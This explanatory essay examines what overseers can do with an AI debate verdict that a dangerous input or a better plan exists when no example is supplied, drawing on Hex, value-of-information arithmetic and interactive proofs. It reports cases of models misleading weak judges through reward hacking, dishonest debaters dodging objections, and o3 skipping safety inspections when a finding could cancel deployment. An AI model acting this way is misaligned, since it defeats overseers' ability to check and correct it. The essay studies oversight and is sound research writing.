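# What overseers can do with a debate verdict that something exists when no example is supplied

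## What a debate verdict says when no example is given

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The verdict can be used to train the debaters. It could also guide the overseer, the person or body that decides whether to release, restrict, repair or shut down an AI system.

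A debate can convince the judge that something exists even though neither debater has produced an example. For instance, the judge may accept that some input would make a model behave dangerously, or that some plan is better than the one under discussion, without being shown the input or the plan. An overseer who receives such a verdict must still decide whether to act on it, and several of the obvious responses are unavailable.

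### How a debate works

Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the other debater loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge cannot survey every destination but can compare two, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The game ends when one debater resigns because it sees nothing more that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater that abandons its line of argument loses.

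A debate of this sort follows one path through a large tree of possible arguments. The hope is that a false answer has a weak point somewhere, and that an opponent as capable as the liar will lead the judge to it. Irving and colleagues express this as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

Counting prime numbers, another of their examples, shows how little the judge may have to check. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below one million and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half to dispute. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about twenty rounds they are down to a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win,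 whichever halves he picks. The last number might be 999,999, which is divisible by three. In that case, the judge accepts Alice's total after checking only one number, which is not a prime.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak part of the argument. The researchers responded by focusing each round on one disputed objection, until the judge had a single narrow claim to rule on. That ruling decided the whole debate. Under their rules, an argument stood if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it. This rule is dangerous when an argument is flawed but too large for either side to find the flaw, a problem researchers call obfuscated arguments.

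### Existence claims and instances

An existence claim is a statement that at least one thing of a given kind exists, such as "there is a prime between 1,000 and 1,010" or "this program fails on some input". An instance is a particular thing that makes the claim true, such as 1,009 for the first claim. The instance is usable if the overseer has it and can run it, test it, block it or carry it out. An existence verdict is the judge's decision that the claim is true, whether or not an instance comes with it.

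The easiest way to win a debate over whether something exists is to produce an example. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker AI models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, with and without a critic. On code, the critic could supply an input on which the program fails, so the judge did not have to take the critic's word. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and judges checked the solutions less once a critic had spoken, which matters because an example is of little use to a judge that does not test it.

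A general argument, by contrast, supports the claim without pointing to an example, as in the prime-counting debate, so the winner may have none to hand over. In an intermediate case, a debater has an example but the judge never sees all of it. Irving and colleagues allow for answers too long to read, with the debaters revealing only small parts. They see a benefit in this, because Alice could warn about a harmful answer from Bob while most of it stays hidden. The overseer can ask for the rest in that case, but asking won't help if the winning argument was general and nobody ever had an example.

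### Hex: a winning move that nobody names

The board game Hex offers a clean example. Two players, Blue and Red, take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Stones never move once placed. The mathematician John Nash proved that whoever goes first can always win, by what game theorists now call a strategy-stealing argument. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch the proof, which in full goes like this:

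1. A completely filled board contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so draws are impossible.
2. The game is finite, with no luck and no hidden information. Since there are no draws, one of the two players must have a winning strategy, meaning a set of replies that wins whatever the opponent does.
3. Suppose it is the second player.
4. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and from there on play the second player's winning strategy. If the strategy ever calls for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player places another stone anywhere and carries on.
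5. An extra stone never hurts its owner. The first player therefore wins as well, and since both cannot win, the supposition in step 3 is false. The winning strategy belongs to the first player.

A judge with no talent for Hex can check every step of the argument. But the only opening move it mentions is "anywhere", and that move is made under a supposition that turns out to be false. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) remark in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* that the theorem guarantees a winning strategy "while offering not the slightest hint of how to actually play it".

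On a three-by-three Hex board, a winning opening can be shown without the theorem. Blue takes the centre. Two empty cells link the centre to Blue's left side, and two others link it to the right. Whenever Red takes one cell of a pair, Blue takes the other, so Blue can always complete the chain. This is a usable example because it gives a specific cell and instructions for the moves that follow. Computer searches have found every winning opening on boards up to nine by nine. For the standard eleven-by-eleven board, *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) gives explicit wins for a player who starts with two stones instead of one. The theorem covers square boards of every size, but Bodwin and Grossman prove that for a wide class of games that includes Hex, finding the winning move can be computationally intractable.

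Suppose two people at eleven-by-eleven boards know the proof and nothing else about the game. One has not started yet and may choose whether to go first or second. The proof shows that this person should go first, because a perfect opponent can always beat the second player but not always the first, though the chooser still has to play well afterwards. The other person is already committed to going first and has 121 empty cells to choose from. At least one of those cells wins, but the proof gives no reason to prefer any of them, so it doesn't help this person choose a move.

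Both people have the same proof, and it is equally certain for both, but they are choosing from different options. The person choosing a seat can choose "go first", and the theorem is about that option. The person who must move has to choose a cell, and the theorem covers the cells only as a group.

Existence proofs do not always help with choosing sides. Bodwin and Grossman describe a game that begins with the first player deciding which side to take in some other game. If that other game has no draws, one of the two sides must win, so a winning choice exists. Knowing this does not help the player choose, because finding out which side wins means solving the other game. A similar problem arises in ordinary Hex, where many players use a swap rule that lets the second player take over the first player's position after seeing the opening stone. Whether to swap depends on whether that particular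 stone wins, which the theorem does not establish.

### Two verdicts and what an overseer can do with them

When the verdict is "a dangerous input exists," the judge has accepted that some input, perhaps a cleverly worded prompt or a hidden trigger phrase, would make a particular AI system do what the overseer wants to prevent. "A better plan exists" means that the judge has accepted that some other plan would do better than the proposal the overseer already has.

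The overseer of the suspect model is in roughly the position of the person choosing a seat. The overseer can release the model or withhold it, and the verdict counts against one of those options. The overseer with the second-best plan is closer to the player facing 121 cells. If Bob had argued only that somewhere on earth suits the traveller better than Alaska, the traveller could put off buying the ticket to Alaska but would not know which other ticket to buy.

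The actions open to an overseer sort as follows.

| Action | Needs an instance? | What the verdict alone allows |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | No | Keep the model or the plan out of use |
| Restrict | No | Admit fewer users, switch off risky functions, or carry out only the reversible part of a plan |
| Monitor | No | Watch for harmful results, without knowing which input to look for |
| Retrain | No | Train against a whole class of behaviour, with no way to test the repair on the input in question |
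| Search further | No | Pay for more testing, or ask for more proposals |
| Shut down | No | Take a running system out of service, or halt a plan under way |
| Reproduce the behaviour | Yes | Nothing |
| Block that input | Yes | Nothing, because a filter has no input to match |
| Carry out that plan | Yes | Nothing |

A "no" in the middle column means only that the overseer can take the action, not that the verdict justifies it. Retraining is hard to classify because a developer can always train a model to refuse a broad category of requests, but cannot confirm that the dangerous input has stopped working if nobody knows what it is. Searching further is the only action meant to find an example, which would make the actions in the last three rows possible. Shutting down requires the least knowledge, which also makes it a natural outcome for a dishonest debater to aim for.

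### How far debate is from deciding releases

AI developers do not yet use debate to decide whether to release a system. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a training method, after which the system can answer without a debate. Most of the work is still on training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions. With a critic arguing that each solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem because length swayed the judge, and a judge with that weakness will accept that an error exists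 when there is none.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that deployment usually involves a simpler arrangement, in which a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. Researchers call this consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared it with debate in experiments with 507 people, on scientific topics that few of them knew. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single adviser brought no improvement. The debates were short, and the experimenters had arranged for about half the judges to start out with a false belief, so higher accuracy may be possible. Still, judges who read a debate were wrong about two times in five, which makes their verdicts a poor basis for shutting anything down. Weaker AI judges mostly gained nothing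 from debate, and some got worse.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how debate might one day support a deployment. In its hypothetical example, an AI company uses an AI agent to do research in a sealed data centre. When the agent has written a paper, a checking model debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The model repeats this several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. One adverse verdict would be enough to withhold the paper even if nobody had found the untrue claim, but the company would have to find the claim to correct it. Buhl and colleagues judge that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

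There is no record of real release decisions made by debate, so much of the evidence has to come from similar situations. Experimenters have told people and models that a text contains an error without saying where, and have asked testers to find triggers planted in models. Companies have withdrawn or repaired products before anyone demonstrated an attack. In all of these cases, people were told that something existed without being given an example, though the claim usually didn't come from a debate.

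## When knowing that something exists changes a decision

An existence verdict is useful to an overseer only if it could change what the overseer does next. Decision theorists measure this usefulness as the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after hearing the information instead of before.

In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to calculate what information is worth, using the example of a construction company bidding for a government contract. The lowest bid wins, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. With that figure the company could bid just below its rival, or stay out if the rival's price would not cover its own costs. The spy's report is worth the extra profit the company can expect from bidding this way. If the company would submit the same bid regardless, the report is worth nothing, however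 accurate.

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, quote a similar case from the statistician Leonard Savage. A businessman wonders whether to wait for a presidential election before buying a property. He would buy whether the Republican or the Democrat won, so he has no reason to wait. Likewise, an overseer who would withhold a model whatever the debate concluded has no reason to hold the debate.

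### The formula

The value of a verdict is

V = Σᵥ P(v) × maxₐ E[U(a) | v] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

where v runs over the possible verdicts, a runs over the actions open to the overseer, U(a) is the payoff from an action, and E is the average over everything the overseer does not know. To get the first term, take each possible verdict, find the best action given that verdict, and average the results according to how likely each verdict is. The second term is the payoff from the best single action chosen without a verdict. The difference cannot be negative for someone who chooses well, since that person can always ignore the verdict. It is zero when one action is best whatever the verdict.

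Information about something very uncertain can still have little value if it is unlikely to change a decision. In a worked example in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) estimate that halving fine-particle emissions from transport would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. Further research would hardly ever change the decision if the policy is worth its cost at 50 strokes prevented, but it could easily reverse the decision if the break-even point is 400.

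Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with the first any result achievable with the second, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. He proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second experiment's output from the first's, for example by discarding part of it. A verdict that comes with an instance is more informative in this sense than the bare verdict, because the overseer can discard the instance. So the instance never hurts an overseer who chooses well, though it may add nothing.

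Many pairs of verdicts can't be ranked this way. Suppose one debate settles whether a dangerous input exists, and another whether anyone is likely to find one within a year. Neither answer can be worked out from the other, since an input may exist that nobody will find. Which debate is more useful therefore depends on the decision.

### A release decision

Suppose an overseer must decide whether to release, withhold or repair a model. Releasing it is worth 10 if it is safe and −90 if it has a dangerous input, in whatever units the overseer cares about. Withholding it is worth 0. Repairing a dangerous model and then releasing it is worth 8, since the repair subtracts 2, but the developers need to know the dangerous input to make the repair. For now, assume that releasing a dangerous model always ends in harm and that the debate always reaches the right verdict, though real debates sometimes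 don't.

If the overseer puts the chance of danger at 5%, releasing the model without a debate has an average value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is better than withholding it. With the verdict, the overseer releases the model in the 95% of cases where it is safe and withholds it in the rest, which raises the average by 4.5 to 9.5. If the verdict comes with an instance, the overseer can repair a dangerous model instead of withholding it, and the average rises to 9.9. The instance adds only 0.4 because the overseer needs it in only 5% of cases.

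At a 99.9% chance of danger, the overseer would withhold the model even without a debate. A verdict that a dangerous input exists would not change that decision. Only a verdict that the model is safe, which has a 0.1% chance, would change it, so the debate is worth 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Supplying the dangerous input as well would add 0.999 × 8, or about 7.99.

| Prior chance of danger | Average payoff without a debate | Value of the verdict | What the instance adds |
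|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.01 | 7.99 |

The verdict is worth most at 10%, because releasing and withholding look equally good there. Above about 56%, the instance is worth more than the verdict. This matters for dangers that overseers already take for granted. If everyone assumes that a model can be jailbroken, meaning that some way of prompting it gets past its safeguards, a debate that ends in "a jailbreak exists" tells them very little, and they still don't have the jailbreak itself.

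These are the values before the debate. Once the overseer knows that a dangerous input exists, the prior no longer matters. Withholding is worth 0 and repair would be worth 8, so obtaining the input is worth up to 8 to the overseer.

The instance is valuable because it makes a new action possible. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, studies how a new action changes the value of information, using the example of a doctor whose patient has a sprained or broken hand. The doctor can do nothing or put the hand in a cast. If surgery becomes available for the worst fractures, diagnostic information is at least as valuable as before, since surgery makes sense only when the doctor is confident that the bone has moved out of place. Adding a gentle course of exercises can make information less valuable, because exercises are a tolerable choice for a doctor who is unsure, so a weak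 clue may no longer change the treatment.

Retraining a model against a whole class of bad behaviour is more like the exercises. Suppose retraining lowered the payoff by 2, needed no instance and always worked. At a 5% chance of danger, the overseer would retrain the model even without a verdict and get 8. The verdict would then be worth 1.9 instead of 4.5, because it would only let the overseer avoid retraining a safe model. The instance would add nothing. In practice, the overseer could not confirm that the retraining had worked.

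### When one repair is not enough

Repairing and releasing the model is worth 8 only if one repair removes the danger. A model may have many dangerous inputs, and fixing one may leave the others working. Repairing and releasing is worth 8 if no dangerous input remains and −92 if one does, which counts both the harm and the wasted repair. If q is the chance that one remains, the average is 8 − 100q. When q is above 8%, withholding the model is better, and having the instance no longer changes the decision.

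The overseer could hold a new debate after each repair. If every round produces another instance, and each repair reduces the payoff by 2, a model with three dangerous inputs is still worth 4 after three repairs, while a model with five is worth nothing after five. But an existence verdict doesn't include the number of dangerous inputs, so an overseer who starts repairing does not know whether two are left or two thousand. The number of repairs needed also depends on what the inputs have in common. Thousands of phrasings may exploit a single weakness, and if the developers can work out the weakness from one example, one repair may be enough, though a filter that blocks only the exact wording of that example probably won't be.

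The developers must also be able to make the repair. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove in a simple model that evaluating an AI system has no value, even before subtracting its cost, if the findings cannot change the repair schedule. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews for a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight, but new code that affected the agent's behaviour was deployed only three times in about five months, and not at all between 12 April and 16 July. A fault found in late April could have waited until July for a code fix. The finding could still have been valuable if it shaped that fix, or if the firm was prepared to take the agent out of service. Zhang and Esposito did not measure how much of the agent's later improvement came from the evaluations.

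### When someone has to find the input

Someone has to find a dangerous input before it can do harm, though the analysis so far has treated its existence as enough. Let f be the probability that someone finds one at any time during the release. It depends on findability, which is the time, skill and money needed to obtain an instance, and on how many people are trying.

If a dangerous input certainly exists, releasing the model has an expected value of 10(1 − f) − 90f = 10 − 100f, which is positive only when f is below 10%. The time span matters a lot, because a chance of 0.2% a week comes to 9.9% over a year.

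We again assume that one repair is enough. For an overseer who knows that a dangerous input exists, the best action now depends on f.

| Chance that someone finds the input | With the verdict alone | With the instance | What the instance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Release | Release without repair | 0 |
| 2% to 10% | Release | Repair, then release | Up to 8 |
| Above 10% | Withhold | Repair, then release | 8 |

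If f, the chance of discovery, is below 10%, an overseer choosing between releasing and withholding the model would release it with or without the verdict. The verdict then has no value for that choice, even though it is true and concerns a real danger. Above 10%, its value grows with f. At a 5% prior chance of danger, the verdict is worth 2 if f is 50%, and it reaches the earlier figure of 4.5 only if discovery is certain.

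The 10% threshold comes from the payoffs. In general, if a harmless release gains B and a harmful one loses L, releasing a model known to have a dangerous input is worthwhile when f is below B / (B + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 9,990, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Testers would find it much harder to show that f is below 0.1% than below 10%, so for catastrophic harms an overseer may have to withhold the model on the verdict alone, because nobody can establish that the input is hard enough to find.

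### How a true verdict can do damage

The principle that information never hurts depends on the overseer being free to choose the best action afterwards. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) consider cases where a fixed rule determines the action instead, such as a legal obligation on how to act on the results of a safety inspection. They prove that better information can then make the expected outcome worse, because the rule can lead to a bad action more often.

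In the release decision, suppose a law requires the overseer to withhold any model once a debate has found that a dangerous input exists. The prior chance of danger is 5% and the chance of discovery is 2%. Releasing the model without a debate has an expected value of 10 − 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 9.9. If the overseer holds the debate, the model must be withheld in the 5% of cases where a dangerous input exists, and the expected value falls to 9.5. The law therefore gives the overseer an incentive not to find out whether such an input exists, though there may still be good reasons for it, for instance if legislators do not trust developers to estimate f honestly.

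A verdict can also change the danger it describes. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where gathering information may change how competitors behave. Attackers who learn that a dangerous input exists may look harder for it. Suppose a published verdict raises the chance of discovery from 6% to 12%, again with a 5% prior. The expected value is 9.7 without a debate and 9.5 with a published one. It falls because, if the model is dangerous, the overseer must now withhold it, though it would otherwise have been worth releasing. A secret verdict would have left the expected value at 9.7.

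### The better plan

An overseer who hears that a better plan exists can search for it. Suppose a search costs 4, a better plan would be worth 20 more than the present one, and the chance that one exists was 30% before the verdict. The overseer may search once, and the search has a 40% chance of finding a better plan if one exists.

Without a verdict, searching has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.4 × 20 − 4 = −1.6, so the overseer should stop and keep the present plan. If the overseer knows that a better plan exists, the expected value of searching is 0.4 × 20 − 4 = 4, so the overseer should search. The debate gives a verdict that one exists 30% of the time, so the verdict is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average.

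Now suppose the search finds an existing plan only 10% of the time. Even if the overseer is certain that a better plan exists, the expected value of searching is 0.1 × 20 − 4 = −2. The overseer won't search whatever the verdict is, so the verdict's value falls from 1.2 to zero, entirely because the search is less reliable. With these numbers, a search must find an existing plan at least 20% of the time before a positive verdict can justify it. If it does so more than two-thirds of the time, the overseer would search without any verdict, and the debate is useful only when a negative verdict prevents a hopeless search and the loss of 4.

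Having the plan itself would be far better. A debate that supplied any better plan that exists would have an expected value of 0.3 × 20 = 6, whether searches succeed 40% of the time or 10%. Supplying the plan therefore adds 4.8 to the value of the verdict alone at the 40% success rate, and the full 6 at the 10% rate.

Allowing more than one search can make the verdict more valuable. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, an overseer who knows the plan exists can keep searching until they find it, which takes 2.5 attempts on average. The search then costs 10 on average and gains 20, so the verdict is worth 3, compared with 1.2 for a single search. An overseer without the verdict has less reason to persist, because each failure is some evidence that there is nothing to find. If the chance were 10% per attempt, the search would cost 40 on average, more than the gain, so persistence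 would not help. Independence is also a generous assumption, because a team that has missed a plan once may keep missing it for the same reason.

The same calculation applies to a dangerous input. If an input exists and attackers have a 5% chance of finding it, releasing the model as it stands is worth 5 and repairing it first is worth 8. Having the input is then worth 3, so a search that works half the time gains 1.5 on average, more than the 1 it uses up. But testers and attackers often use similar methods, so if the overseer's testers find the input quickly, the 5% estimate was probably too low.

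### Where the probabilities come from

Every figure above follows from assumed probabilities and payoffs, which the theory does not supply. Jackson and colleagues require the user to express all uncertainty as probability distributions before the calculation starts, and they note that the difficulty of doing this has held back the use of such methods in health impact modelling. For their stroke example, they could draw on published estimates of how pollution affects the risk. For a new AI model, an overseer would need to estimate the chance that a dangerous input exists, the chance that someone finds it, and the size of the harm, all from much less data.

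This problem arises in *The Oracle's Gambit (2026)*, a game-theoretic model of AI release. The researchers estimate the capabilities of AI systems by asking a panel of language models to judge benchmark evidence. But the cost of delaying a release differs between laboratories and outsiders cannot observe it, so the researchers try a range of costs to find where the choice between releasing and delaying is close. This is a sensible way to find the threshold, but it does not show whether a particular release falls above or below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* raises the related difficulty that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, lose value when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model.

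An overseer with the payoffs in the release example only needs to know whether f is above or below 10%. If all the credible estimates lie between 0.5% and 3%, the disagreement does not affect whether to release. If they run from 1% to 30%, the overseer cannot decide from the formula, and would do better to find out more about f than to hold another debate about whether the input exists.

### How people and AI models use information

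The theory also describes an ideal decision-maker, and experiments give several reasons to doubt that real overseers would behave like one. None of the experiments involved people overseeing AI systems.

People often gather too little information. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) asked participants to judge whether job candidates had scored above a set bar on a test. Participants could buy up to five imperfect clues about each candidate at five cents apiece. In theory, they should always have bought at least three, but the median was two, and in nearly a quarter of cases they bought none. Participants misjudged 25% of candidates when they chose how many clues to buy, compared with 16% when they had to look at all five.

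An overseer may be drawn to the near-certainty of an existence verdict even when the question it settles doesn't matter to the decision. *Belief updating and the demand for information* (Ambuehl and Li, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which people generally undervalued high-quality information but disproportionately liked information that might leave them certain. An overseer with the same tastes might run a debate on whether a jailbreak exists when a rough estimate of how long it takes to find one would be more useful.

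People also let information sway them after waiting for it, even when it should make no difference. Bastardi and Shafir asked students to play a loan officer deciding on a mortgage applicant with an unpaid debt. When students knew from the start that the debt was $5,000, 71% rejected the application. Other students heard that it was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could find out the next day. Most would presumably have rejected the applicant in either case, but 75% waited. Those who waited then learned that the debt was $5,000, and in the end only 44% of the whole second group rejected the application. An overseer might likewise be willing to release a model because its dangerous input is nearly impossible to find, but hold a debate to be thorough and then feel bound to act on the result.

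AI models that make such decisions can give too little weight to the probability of a problem. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models a choice between inspecting safety evidence and deploying a system immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting earned nothing. If every problem led to failure, inspection would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10%, and 105 points when it was 70%. Yet that change raised the rate of inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the problem had a much larger effect, raising the inspection rate of OpenAI's o3 from 15% to 89%. The models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value and cited the probabilities, even though these had little effect on their choices.

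Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence that might oblige them to act, as the overseer bound by a law to withhold might. All four models always inspected when inspection was free and carried no obligations. When a finding would have to be fixed and might delay or cancel the deployment, o3 inspected 40% of the time. It inspected 86% of the time when it had a duty to fix the problem but faced no threat of cancellation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 inspected every time under these last two conditions.

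## How existence is proved without an example, and when the example can be recovered

In the release example, an overseer who already expected danger gained far more from having the dangerous input than from hearing that one existed. Whether a debate supplies the input depends on how the winner argued. In many debates the winner does supply it, because the rules allow no other way to win.

### When the rules make the winner name an example

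Suppose Alice claims that some plan survives every objection. As a formula, her claim is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which reads "there is a plan x such that, for every objection y, the judge H still approves x as an answer to the question q". Irving and colleagues treat such a formula as a game in which Alice chooses x, then her opponent Bob chooses y. Alice's move names a plan, so if she wins, the overseer has the plan. The claim "some input makes this model misbehave" needs only Alice's move, because the judge can run the model on her input and see the result.

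Complexity theorists sort questions by the resources needed to answer them. P contains the questions a computer can answer in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in reasonable time. For example, a completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. One such question is who wins at Go when the game has a turn limit. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

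Two debaters could therefore settle whether the first player wins at Hex by playing a game. The debater arguing for the first player would have to place an opening stone. With perfect play that stone would be a winning move, which Nash's proof does not provide.

Real debaters do not have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than it takes to do the task itself. For an existence claim, the debate runs as follows:

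1. Alice writes down the instance.
2. She writes out every step of the check that it qualifies. Where a step needs human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
3. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
4. The judge examines only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

In one example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice's instance is a plan for reviewing the published studies, with a justification for each part. If Bob objects that she wrongly excluded a study for poor methods, human raters look only at that study. Raters may disagree, so Alice has to state in advance how likely a rater is to agree with her. If she says three-quarters and about that share agree, she wins.

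The amount of human judgement does not grow with the length of the argument. But the theorem's measure of Alice's work excludes the time she needs to find the instance. The protocol makes an instance easy to check, but it does not help a debater find one.

The judge may also reach a verdict without reading the instance Alice wrote down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that for a computation with a million steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits of the debate. An overseer should therefore keep the whole transcript, since the dangerous input may be in a part the judge skipped. The same paper describes a debate in which the two sides trace a claim through a logical circuit, and whoever says an "or" is true must point to a true branch. An existence claim is a long "or": this input is dangerous, or that one is, and so on. With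 1,024 candidate inputs, ten choices between two branches lead to a single input, so the winner has named it by the end.

### Winning without an example

The Hex proof worked by contradiction, and a similar argument shows that 221 is not prime. By a theorem of Fermat's, if an odd number p is prime, dividing 2 to the power p − 1 by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2²²⁰ by 221 leaves 16. The judge can check this quickly, because 2²⁴ leaves 1, and 220 is nine times 24 plus 4, so 2²²⁰ leaves the same remainder as 2⁴. Because the remainder is not 1, 221 must have a divisor other than 1 and itself, but the calculation doesn't identify one. The test stays quick for numbers with hundreds of digits, while finding a divisor can become infeasible.

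Counting can also prove that something exists without producing an example. There are 168 primes below 1,000 and 169 below 1,010, and the debaters can establish each total by the halving method described earlier. Since the totals differ, a prime must lie between 1,000 and 1,010. The judge may have tested only two numbers, and neither need be 1,009, the prime in that range.

A debater can also split an existence claim into supporting claims about other things. Suppose the judge would accept that a model has a dangerous input if most of 99 similar models have one, and Alice says that 66 do. If "most" is false, at least 17 of her 66 cases must be wrong, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking a single case at random. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They measure how sensitive a conclusion is to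 errors in its parts, which is about 4 here, matching Bob's one-in-four chance. If the cases have to be split again, and each split has a sensitivity of 4, Bob's chance is at least 1 in 16 after two levels and 1 in 64 after three, so the debate must be repeated many times. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When Alice wins this way, the overseer has good evidence about other models but still has no input to block.

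Alice could instead split the claim into candidates: input 1 is dangerous, or input 2 is, and so on. Applying Li and colleagues' definition to this case gives a sensitivity of 1 if she says that a dangerous input exists. She must mark at least one candidate as dangerous, and if no dangerous input exists, Bob catches her by checking any candidate she marked. If she says that none of a million candidates is dangerous, the sensitivity is a million, because a single mistake would reverse her conclusion. Under the protocol, a debater whose argument is too sensitive loses immediately. So if Alice denies that a dangerous input exists and loses for this reason, the overseer should not conclude from her loss that one exists.

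### Counting solutions with a single prover

In an interactive proof, one powerful but untrustworthy prover answers unpredictable questions from a weaker verifier. The prover can prove to the verifier how many solutions a formula has without giving any of them.

For example, suppose the formula is "x is 1 or y is 1", where x and y are each 0 or 1. The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The prover claims that three of the four combinations of x and y make the formula true. If so, the expression should add up to 3 over all four.

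1. The prover adds the expression over both values of y and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that this gives 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, which add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The sum x + 1 is now 6.
3. The prover sends the original expression with x set to 5, which is 5 − 4y. The verifier checks that this gives 5 at y = 0 and 1 at y = 1, which add up to 6.
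4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's expression gives −23, and so does the original, since 5 + 7 − 35 = −23.

The verifier evaluated the original expression only at x = 5 and y = 7, which is not one of the four combinations. A prover who lied about the total would have to send a wrong expression at some point. A wrong expression matches the right one at so few values that a number picked at random from a large range almost always exposes it. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations but adds only one round, so a verifier can become confident that a formula with billions of combinations has a solution without seeing one.

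This requires a formula that the verifier can evaluate at values such as 5 and 7, but nobody can ask a human rater for a judgement halfway between two outputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the general theorem that one prover can establish anything in PSPACE fails when the computation depends on a human rater. This is one reason to use two debaters.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single prover is enough under extra assumptions. One is that the conclusion would stay the same if a small share of the judgements were wrong. If that share is 1%, the verifier in one of their protocols checks 200 judgements at random, however many the computation used. "At least one of these million inputs is dangerous" fails this condition when exactly one is, because a single wrong judgement would reverse the conclusion. If the prover supplies the input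 and many people judge the model's response, the claim that this input is dangerous may well meet the condition. The other assumption is that the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, which is easier to arrange for a database than for human opinion. Both protocols also need a description of the task. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify work that the overseer cannot describe, such as choosing between plans when the overseer cannot say what makes one better than another.

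### Examples that are hidden or too long to write down

Sometimes the prover has an example and wants to keep it secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Alice claims that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She swaps the three colours at random and seals each country's colour in an envelope. Bob picks two neighbouring countries and opens their envelopes. He sees that their colours differ, but the random swap keeps him from learning anything else about her colouring. They then repeat the process with a new random swap. If the map has 100 borders and no valid colouring exists, Bob has at least a 1% chance of picking a bad border each time, so Alice's chance of passing 2,000 rounds is at most about 2 in a billion. Security specialists already use such proofs, as a later section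 describes.

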